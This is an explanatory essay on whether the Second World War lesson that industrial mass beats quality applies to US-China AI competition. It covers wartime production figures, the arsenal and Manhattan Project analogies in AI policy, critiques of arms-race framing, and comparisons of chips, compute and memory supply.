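# Does the Second World War lesson that mass beats quality apply to AI competition?

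## What is the wartime lesson, and what does it depend on?

In the Second World War, the Allies (chiefly the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) produced far more weapons than the Axis powers (Germany, Japan and Italy). Some German weapons were better, one for one, than those they faced, but Germany still lost. Military writers often conclude that in a long war, many adequate weapons beat a few excellent ones. This lesson contrasts industrial mass (the quantity of equipment, energy and trained people that a side can produce and keep in use) with a qualitative edge (the superiority of each unit over its rival counterpart). Politicians and analysts now apply this contrast to artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China are the main competitors.

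The military writer Bing West gives a typical version of the lesson in *Quantity Vs. Quality In Warfare* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank. He argues that if both sides have equal political will, mass will overwhelm a smaller force of higher quality. The idea dates back to the end of the war. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the US War Production Board, published a balance sheet of the belligerents' war production. *Resource mobilization for World War II* quotes his view that the cold figures "probably tell the story of this war in its essentials".

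Some proponents extend the claim well beyond the Second World War. Tangredi (2023), in *Bigger Fleets Win*, looked at 28 naval wars and found that the side with the larger fleet won 25 of them. Tangredi limits the claim to navies of equal professional competence. Large fleets also usually belonged to rich states, so the count cannot separate the effect of fleet size from that of wealth.

### The production figures

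West's main example is the tank war on the eastern front. The German Panther, new in 1943, had a gun with a longer range than the Soviet T-34's. West compares 1,800 Panthers built that year with 24,000 T-34s, a ratio of about thirteen to one. The Panther figure is about right, but Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, gives 24,000 as the Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns of every type. For T-34s alone, OnWar, a reference site on military vehicles, lists 15,529, and other counts come to about 15,700. The true ratio was therefore between eight and nine to one.

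Even the corrected ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because the Panther was one German model among many. German factories produced 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, so the Soviet Union led by a little over two to one. The Soviet lead was widest in 1942, at four to one, before the Panther existed. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) describes how the German army met superior Soviet tanks in 1941 and responded with new designs that overtook them only by 1943. So in the best-known example of mass defeating quality, the Soviet Union was at first ahead in both numbers and quality.

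American aircraft production is a clearer example. US Army Air Forces statistics, reproduced in ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, record 6,028 military aircraft accepted from factories in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944. Monthly output rose from 255 in January 1940 to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944. About a fifth of the 299,230 aircraft accepted between January 1940 and August 1945 were trainers. These count toward mass because an air force needs new pilots to fly its new fighters. Harrison (1998) puts 1944 output of combat aircraft alone at 74,100 for the United States, 34,100 for Germany and 21,000 for Japan.

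| Comparison | More numerous side | Less numerous side | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "T-34s" and Panthers, 1943, as West has it | 24,000 | 1,800 | 13 to 1 | Hoover Institution |
| T-34s and Panthers, 1943, corrected | 15,529 | 1,800 | 8.6 to 1 | OnWar for the T-34s |
| All Soviet and German tanks and self-propelled guns, 1943 | 24,000 | 10,700 | 2.2 to 1 | Harrison (2000) |
| The same, 1942 | 24,700 | 6,200 | 4 to 1 | Harrison (2000) |
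| Allied and Axis combat aircraft, 1942–44 | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 to 1 | Harrison (1998) |

Tanks may be poor evidence for the lesson. The historian Phillips Payson O'Brien points out in a column for the economics site VoxEU that they usually made up 5 to 10 per cent of German munitions output, while aircraft made up half or more. The United States, Britain and Japan each put at least 70 per cent of their munitions output into the war in the air and at sea. O'Brien also thinks land battles destroyed surprisingly little equipment. West says Germany lost 1,612 armoured vehicles at Kursk, the great tank battle of July 1943, while O'Brien puts German armour losses there at about 0.2 per cent of annual output. If he means output of all munitions, that is a few hundred vehicles, and West's figure probably includes damaged tanks that the Germans later repaired.

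On any reasonable count, the Allies still built at least twice as much of nearly everything as the Axis. But the ratio was closer to two, three or five to one than to thirteen to one, and that matters for judging how large a qualitative edge mass can overcome.

### Quality on the winning side

The side with more weapons also led in several of the most important technologies, so the war was not a straight test of quantity against quality. Britain and the United States were ahead in short-wave radar small enough to fit in an aircraft. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read much of Germany's enciphered radio traffic. O'Brien, in *How the War was won*, judges British equipment often superior to German, particularly in air defence and at sea. He considers the American P-51 Mustang the best fighter of the war and notes that its engine was a British design. Germany's clearest lead was in ballistic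 missiles. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, estimates that Germany built up to 6,000 of them and used them mainly against civilians, while the Allies built none. Harrison's table also lists four atomic weapons for the Allies and none for the Axis.

The atomic bomb complicates both the claim that mass beats quality and the opposite claim. It was a qualitative leap made possible by industrial mass. The United States could put vast resources into a project that might have failed while it went on building bombers and ships by the thousand. As Harrison observed in 1998, nobody could count on the bomb until it existed, so the Allies had to plan on winning by numbers.

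Severini and Biddle, writing in *Lawfare* about the American and Chinese navies, draw on the Second World War to argue that organisation and doctrine shape who wins, as well as numbers and technology. Harrison gives great weight to economics, but he thinks German and Japanese forces would have kept winning throughout the war if the quantities had been equal. Before invading France, the British and Americans built up an advantage of about three to one over the forces opposite them, and they needed it. Quality mattered a great deal, but enough extra soldiers, tanks and aircraft would cancel it, and the Allies could field that many.

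### Five conditions

That outcome depended on particular facts about weapons, factories and the length of the war. Five of them carry most of the weight.

1. Every unit costs materials, labour and time. A tank takes steel, machine tools and working hours, so each refinement comes at the price of tanks not built. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about two thirds the size of Germany's, yet it produced four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns. Harrison attributes this to mass production. Soviet commanders accepted few models and rare upgrades in return for volume, while the German army and air force kept asking for specialised weapons and constant improvement. In January 1944 German industry had 42 types of aircraft in production and 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle; the Soviet figures for that year were 18 and 6. Long production runs made each unit cheaper too. An essay on the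 T-34 hosted by Harvard University reports that the cost of the tank and the time needed to build it both fell by half between 1941 and 1943.

2. Fighting uses units up. If weapons lasted for ever, the stock on the first day would matter more than the rate of replacement. Much of the wastage happened away from any battle. By 1943, according to O'Brien's VoxEU column, the Axis powers were losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in combat, partly because fuel shortages had cut pilot training and partly because new factories were turning out flawed machines. Of the first 200 Panthers at Kursk, West writes, more than 150 were out of action within 48 hours, mostly through breakdowns. Production alone was therefore not enough. In 1944 Germany built slightly more combat aircraft than the Soviet Union, 34,100 against 33,200, and got little good from them without the fuel and the pilots.

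3. The contest lasts long enough for production to tell. In 1941 the Allied great powers had twice the combined economic output of the Axis, and they were losing. Harrison divides the war at about the beginning of 1942. Before that, surprise, speed and skill let Germany and Japan defeat richer opponents; afterwards the war became one of attrition, in which each side tries to destroy the other's units faster than it loses its own. The Axis plans assumed short campaigns, and until 1941 the assumption was often correct: France fell in six weeks. Factories are slow. Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet*, notes that American planners expected mobilisation to take 18 months, and that many items took two to three years to reach full production. The United States could wait, with an ocean on either side, and it deliberately put off its most intense campaigns until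 its industry was ready. The Soviet Union had no such luxury. For some 21 months, from the autumn of 1941 to the summer of 1943, the struggle in the east was close to even, and for most of that time the Soviet Union was losing.

4. The quality gap is bounded and tends to shrink. Three ordinary tanks may beat one that is twice as good. If the better tank were worth a thousand of the others, no factory programme would help. In the war the gaps stayed within a range that production could cover, and they kept closing, because both sides learned from captured equipment and from their own defeats. After the Panther appeared, the Soviet Union fitted the T-34 with a larger gun and carried on building it. Tangredi gives the same reason for the success of larger fleets, in a passage that AIDN, an Australian defence industry network, quotes: technological advantages were "inevitably short-lived" between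 competent near-equals. The qualification about near-equals is doing a lot of work there.

5. Neither side can quickly turn superior quality into more output, or into still better quality. A Panther could not make steel or design its successor. The Me 262 jet fighter was faster than anything the Allies flew and did nothing to increase Germany's supply of jet engines.

The last condition came closer to failing than people tend to remember, because better armies can capture factories. By 1942 the Axis powers controlled territory whose pre-war output was about $1,550 billion in 1990 prices, roughly double what they had started with. The Allied total, leaving out China, was about $1,750 billion. On paper, the early advantage in quality had almost erased the Axis's economic disadvantage. The Allies kept their lead because the conquered territory yielded much less than its pre-war output suggested.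 Harrison finds that incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered. Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poorer farming regions of the east, which it had invaded for their resources. Meanwhile American output nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944. If occupied Europe had been as productive under German rule as it was before, the gap in production in 1943 might have been much smaller.

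### The terms of AI competition

Whether the same conditions hold for AI depends partly on what the units are and what they cost. An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The computers repeat this process many times, often for weeks or months. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable hardware. Running a trained model to do work, such as answering a question, writing a program or recognising a vehicle in drone footage, is called inference.

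Training an AI model and running it (inference) both use computing power, or compute, which in practice means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. A training run uses a fixed amount of compute, however many people later use the model, whereas the total used for inference grows with every task. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can lose that status because newer models are better.

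The wartime parallel is loose but useful. Training a model is closer to designing a tank than to building one. Manufacture corresponds to copying the weights, which costs almost nothing. Inference is more like fuel, since each hour of use takes up chips and power. Use does not wear a model out, though the chips it runs on do age, and a model can lose its value when a better one appears. Most important for the fifth condition, an AI model, unlike a tank, can help with the research that produces its successor.

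"Competition" in AI can also mean three different things. Countries may compete to have developers with the most capable models at a given date. They may compete for economic gain, which is the extra output that firms, hospitals and public offices get from using AI, whoever built it. Or they may compete for military strength in weapons, intelligence and planning. A country could have the best model but use it in few of its factories, or be some months behind the frontier and still put adequate models into far more drones than its rivals.

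Mass may matter more for some prizes than for others, because attrition is specific to war. In economic competition, neither side has to destroy the other's machines, and both can grow richer in the same year. Developers racing to build better models have no battlefield losses to replace, but they must spend heavily on chips and electricity, and a rival may learn from whatever the leader releases. Of the three, only a long war fought with AI-guided weapons would look much like the contest of 1942 to 1945, and even there the software in each weapon would be nearly free to copy.

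## Who compares AI competition with the Second World War, and what do they conclude?

American writers on AI draw two opposed lessons from the Second World War. Some invoke the "arsenal of democracy", President Franklin Roosevelt's phrase of December 1940 for a country whose factories would arm the enemies of the Axis. They want more power plants, data centres and chips, and government contracts to get them built faster. Others invoke the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and want a concentrated push to reach a breakthrough before China does. That breakthrough is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at almost every mental task, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

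The advice conflicts when money or time is short. If volume decides the contest, neither a few months' lead in the best model nor secrecy matters much. But a rival's larger electricity grid may not help it in time if being first is what decides the contest.

### Factories, grids and data centres

Benson Pham, a politics graduate of San Diego State University, gives a full version of the arsenal analogy in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. The essay appeared in the Hamiltonian Journal, which belongs to the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy organisation with university chapters, so it is a young writer's view rather than official policy. Pham compares the United States today with the United States of 1940, when creating an industry that could make enough tanks and aircraft was harder than designing better ones. In his analogy, compute and energy take the place of steel and rubber.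 He reports that data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection, and that a single campus may need power on the scale of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

No company can rebuild the grid or rewrite the permitting rules by itself, and Pham thinks the government has to do that part, as it did in the war. Under Roosevelt's War Production Board, private firms ran the factories, while the government paid for many of the plants and guaranteed to buy their output. Pham also uses Sematech as a model. Fourteen American chip companies formed this consortium in the 1980s, when Japanese producers were winning the market. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget.

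Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium with a private-sector majority on its board. It would coordinate energy permits, grid connections and shared computing, pay for research that no single firm has reason to fund, and run competitive procurement. It could not develop its own AGI products, and Congress would have to renew it every five years. Pham expects companies to try to capture the programme for their own benefit, and relies on audits and the five-year renewal requirement to guard against this.

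Pham's argument rests on the claim that physical infrastructure is the bottleneck and that markets cannot clear it unaided. Pham also claims that the nation that consolidates this infrastructure first will set the terms of the century. This second claim has no parallel in 1940, since the wartime United States had time to catch up and did not need to be first. Pham grants that the United States now leads in raw computing capacity and private investment, which makes it an odd match for the under-armed country of 1940.

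Colonel Eric McCoy of the US Army Materiel Command argues for mass more directly, though he writes about weapons, not AI. His model in *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base* (2025) is the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel. American yards built 2,710 of them between 1941 and 1945, and cut construction time from more than 230 days to 42 by simplifying the design, welding instead of riveting, and prefabricating sections. His counterexample is the F-35 fighter. He expects its lifetime cost to exceed $2 trillion, and its expense has forced the military to cut planned flying hours by 21 per cent. He wants the Pentagon to reward designs that factories can make quickly, and to sign multi-year contracts so that suppliers are confident enough to invest.

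McCoy's premise is that war consumes equipment faster than a peacetime industry can replace it. He writes that Ukraine uses 10,000 drones a month, enough to empty the whole American inventory within weeks. This argument about attrition applies to AI only through the drones and missiles that carry it, because AI models can be copied and don't have to be built one at a time.

In the same article, McCoy recommends the Manhattan Project as a model. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, paid for three methods of enriching uranium at once and for a separate route through plutonium, knowing that some might fail. McCoy concludes that delay is a greater danger than failure. He sees no conflict between this example and the Liberty ships, and the wartime United States was rich enough to do both, though a country with less to spend would have had to choose.

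Other writers have extended the language of the arsenal from weapons to data centres. Fortune (2026) reported a call to treat data centres as an essential part of the Pentagon's arsenal, on the grounds that future wars will favour the side that can sense, decide and act faster. Richards (2026), in *America Won't Lose the AI Race for Lack of Ideas*, warns that the country might lose the race for lack of compute, and places the "front line" in Box Elder County, Utah, where some 4,000 people had filed formal objections to a proposed data centre's water use. The developers withdrew their application but plan to try again.

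### The bomb as a model

The best-known comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. His comparison is mostly about how governments come to take a new technology seriously. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, but officials played it down. Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for experiments that were central to the work. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee in charge ignored the finding for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner expected AI to follow the same course, with years of disbelief, then alarm, then an enormous state programme.

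In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects that programme in 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He does not expect the state to seize the companies outright, and suggests that their relationship with the Pentagon might roughly resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He calls his main claim descriptive, but the chapter also seems to argue for the project, which he calls the only sane option.

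Aschenbrenner argues that private companies could not manage alone because they cannot protect model weights from Chinese spies and would find it hard to stop for a safety problem in a tight race. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. These arguments depend on his belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, perhaps even with a lead of only months. Without that belief, there is much less reason to hide the researchers away or to hurry.

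Yet his Manhattan Project also relies heavily on industrial production. He thought that "industrial mobilization" would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, above all the need to supply the 100 gigawatts of electricity that one such cluster might use. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, so he feared that it could outbuild its rival. In his scenario, the project's director would have to put the American economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing. He also mentions that the B-29, the bomber that dropped the atomic bombs, cost more to develop than the bombs did.

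The same mixture appears in official advice. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000, put AGI first among the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Although the program is named after the atomic bomb project, the measures proposed for it are industrial ones, similar to those the War Production Board used. The commissioners wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

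The commissioners' published summary offered little argument for such a large proposal. They judged that the United States already led in most of the ingredients of AI, while China was advancing rapidly. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". That claim is too weak to justify a race to the finish, because it leaves open whether the country that comes second catches up a year or two later.

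A year later, President Donald Trump used the comparison for a much more modest project. His executive order of 24 November, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It instructs the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train AI models that can propose and test hypotheses. Officials had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

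The order is based on the premise that pooling data and computers will speed up discovery, which would be worth trying even without competition from China. It contains no AGI programme, and it does not merge companies or move their researchers to a secret site. Its implementation depends on money that Congress has made available. Scientific American noted that Trump set no defined budget for the mission and signed the order after massive cuts to research grants. Pham welcomes the mission but complains that it has no means of coordinating private industry.

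When the White House announced the same order in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), it used a different analogy, saying that the legacy of the Apollo Program had inspired the order. Apollo was a civilian project with a publicly declared goal, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret weapons programme. If one policy can resemble two such different projects, the comparison shows how large and urgent the president wanted the effort to seem, but very little about how to run it.

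*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at its peak. The same share today would be about $100 billion a year. The article adds that investors had already committed roughly as much per year to Stargate, a single data-centre project centred on Texas. A call for a Manhattan Project for AI therefore need not be mainly about money. A government project would add secrecy, a single command and the power to give AI priority for scarce goods.

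Whether AI needs those things depends on what kind of technology it is. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a direct reply to *Situational Awareness*, treats AI as possible "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products. A government can keep its weapons secret without controlling everyone who makes the ingredients. The reply considers electricity a better precedent. Every tank factory depended on it, yet private firms developed and spread it, and no state ran a secret project to get it first. This is a good objection to treating AI as a single bomb-like invention, and it supports the arsenal analogy, since electricity is an input that a country needs in bulk. But electricity could not do research. If AI systems can do much of the work of designing better ones, a secret held for a few months might be worth more than any secret about generators. Gibbons (2026), in *The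 Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### The language of siege

Chinese official writing about AI uses a different part of the vocabulary of war, that of surviving when supplies are cut off. The stated goal is "independent and controllable" AI, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Much of this is a response to American export controls on advanced chips, and the state gives its heaviest support to the semiconductor industry.

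*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines coverage of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua accused the United States of trying to "strangle" Chinese industry and credited Chinese companies with breaking through a "technology blockade". Neither phrase refers specifically to the Second World War. The closest wartime parallel is the effort to deprive an enemy of materials, which American policy somewhat resembles. For example, the same congressional commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) proposed a single body to bring together the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions.

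Xinhua bases its argument on the premise that sanctions force a country to innovate. The evidence from the war is mixed at best, since German engineers were inventive but fuel shortages still left Axis pilots badly trained. Chinese engineers seem to have noticed this weakness in the argument. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, users who cheered DeepSeek's R1 model also pointed out that the company still depended on CUDA, the software used to program chips from the American company Nvidia.

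Individual researchers also use arms-race language, but with less patriotism. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level chip software at DeepSeek and expects AI to match his skill within a year. Liu sees no point in slowing down because other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he says he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

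### Does the comparison choose the answer in advance?

Liu and Widder compared how the US government, Chinese state media and users of Reddit and Zhihu talked about DeepSeek, and concluded that the AI race is not simply a fact that commentators describe. Their main complaint is that officials cite a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and later cite those same things as proof of the race. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell it in China under the export controls. American officials took DeepSeek's success with the weaker chip as a reason for tighter controls.

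Their more telling example, about scale, is R1, which performed competitively with a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals needed. Investors at first concluded that the world might need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. American officials argued the opposite, that data centres should be built faster. When an expensive success and a cheap one both lead to the same recommendation, it is fair to suspect that people chose the recommendation before considering the evidence.

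Despite this suspicion, the officials could have been right. A more efficient method gets more out of each chip, so a side with many chips may gain as much from it as a side with few, or more. The belief in a race can also reinforce itself and still be true, because if both governments spend and restrict as though they were racing, each does face a rival that is trying to get ahead.

Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, finds the same habit in a memorandum that the US defence secretary signed on 9 January 2026. The memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, in a sentence about replacing parts of computer systems quickly. Singh objects that nobody has to defend the phrase in an order to subordinates. She adds that only the AI companies can measure who is winning, and that they profit from the answer. Outsiders can test released models, so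 her claim about measurement goes too far for those, but it is a reasonable worry about unreleased ones.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts more of the case for racing than these critics do. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities count as a lead, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination, and why people who fear Chinese AI pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals and alliances. Someone who believes industrial capacity wins wars would ask the same questions of those who want a Manhattan Project for AI. Finally, he asks everyone in the debate why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all those other strengths irrelevant.

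The best reply to the critics is that a loaded comparison can still direct attention to a real constraint. Pham may be right about the grid even if the claims about the century are wrong. The seven-year wait for a grid connection exists whether or not anyone calls it a front, and readers can check Aschenbrenner's claim about Chinese generating capacity without accepting his views on superintelligence. The premise that the first country to reach AGI wins is much harder to check, because no one has yet seen how the second country would respond.

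The war framing still affects who has to justify themselves. In an ordinary planning dispute, the developers in Box Elder County would have to show that the valley has enough water. If the county is treated as a front line, the 4,000 objectors would have to explain why they are delaying the war effort.

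## Who has more chips, computing power and electricity?

The data centre planned for Box Elder County would sit near the end of a long production chain, which starts with machines that print circuits on silicon, runs through chip factories, memory makers and server assembly, and ends at a power line. The United States and its allies control most of the early stages, while China has far more electricity to spare. A surplus of electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips, or the reverse, because computing needs both. Overall, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China.

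### From silicon to the socket

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer lines, so a manufacturer can fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, the shortest wavelength in commercial chipmaking. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use an older kind. It must then expose each fine layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

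Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, measures the effect in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

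The difference in volume is larger still. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), compares factory capacity. TSMC alone has over 11 times as much capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation as SMIC and the Chinese technology company Huawei have for 7-nanometre chips.

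An AI processor also needs a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85 per cent of the HBM market, and the American company Micron has the rest. US rules have banned HBM sales to China since December 2024, and the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce its own. Specialised plants then join the processor and memory in a single package. Processors, memory and packaging are in short supply even for American buyers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

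Finished chips go into servers, which are housed in data centres. American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data-centre infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues also score each layer of the industry from 0 to 4, based on market share. They count the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among America's partners.

| Layer | United States | Partners | China |
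|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (phone networks, cables) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices (phones, drones, robots) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In semiconductors, the United States on its own scores about the same as China. It leads only when its allies are counted, and the alliance's most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade of Taiwan would hurt China too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times the American level. But the risk of that harm protects Taiwan's factories much less than the oceans protected American factories in the war.

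Scores based on market share can also mislead. They count every percentage point equally, so they can understate the importance of ASML, the only company that sells EUV lithography machines. The Rhodium table is better for showing who would win a long commercial contest than who could cut off the other side's supplies.

### Seven times the compute

The figure of seven comes from the China analyst Dan Wang, who wrote in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency (*America and China*, November 2026) that the United States had "roughly seven times as much compute capacity" as China. Wang gives no method, but his figure agrees with an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, which used customs records and estimates of domestic production. Epoch AI calculated that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips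 that China makes itself.

An older estimate by Epoch AI gave China a larger share, 15 per cent of the world's computing power in large AI clusters in May 2025, compared with about three quarters for the United States. That estimate came from a list of known sites that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, so comparing the two estimates does not show that China's share has since fallen by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

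China's share is lower still when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country and about 4 per cent of the world total of 17.1 million that Stanford HAI reports.

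An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Analysts convert other chips to H100e by dividing their peak number of operations per second by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. This lets them add up very different chips, but it leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality. Those omissions probably favour Huawei in most comparisons, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's.

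None of these shares measures how much foreign compute Chinese companies rent. A count by location assigns a data centre in Malaysia to Malaysia even if a Chinese developer uses every chip in it. Goujon and colleagues name foreign cloud rental as one of the main ways around the chip shortage, and Alibaba and ByteDance are investing heavily in capacity outside China. Chinese developers can therefore use more compute than there is in China, but nobody outside those companies seems to know how much more.

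Both countries are adding to a total supply of computing power that is growing about as fast as American aircraft production did in the Second World War. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. Monthly American aircraft output multiplied by an average of about 2.4 each year between January 1940 and its peak in March 1944. Private companies are providing most of the money for computing power. The largest American technology firms will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2 per cent of American GDP, which is five times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

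The aircraft figures count only the number of aircraft, whereas much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of AI processors that the American company Broadcom shipped for Google rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026. The total computing power of those shipments doubled because the processors were also more powerful on average.

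How fast capacity is growing also depends on what is measured. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, while capacity for "agentic inference", which means running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6 times. Agentic inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, both of which have improved quickly. The amount of useful work this capacity produces depends partly on software.

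One of the conditions behind the wartime lesson is that fighting uses units up. AI competition doesn't destroy chips, and companies keep them for three to six years. But if capacity grows 2.6 times in a year, more than 60 per cent of it is less than a year old, so fast growth makes the old stock matter less, much as destruction did in the war.

That should help a follower, which needs to match only the leader's recent output, not everything the leader has ever bought. But China is further behind in chip production than in installed compute. It has about a seventh as much installed compute as America, but Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce less than a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026. Unless China can keep importing or smuggling large numbers of chips, its share of computing power will fall.

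### Fewer chips, and weaker ones

China is the natural country to test whether mass can beat quality in computing, and Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips into one unit, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and Huawei's next system is to link 8,192. CloudMatrix uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power, but China has enough energy to supply it.

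China trails the United States in the quantity of AI chips as well as their quality. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so in computing power Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its chips would provide only 6 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped chips totalling 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter alone.

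Epoch estimates that about half a million of Huawei's 1.5 million chips rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and it expects the stockpile to run out this year. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which suits them to only part of the work of running a model. Only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's lead in 2026 would be nearly 200 to 1.

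Epoch's breakdown of that ratio is the closest thing in AI to a comparison of tank numbers with tank quality. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of it. By 2028, China should close much of the quantity gap as its memory factories expand, cutting it to 11 times, but the quality gap should widen to 9 times. Nvidia's overall lead would still be about 100 to 1.

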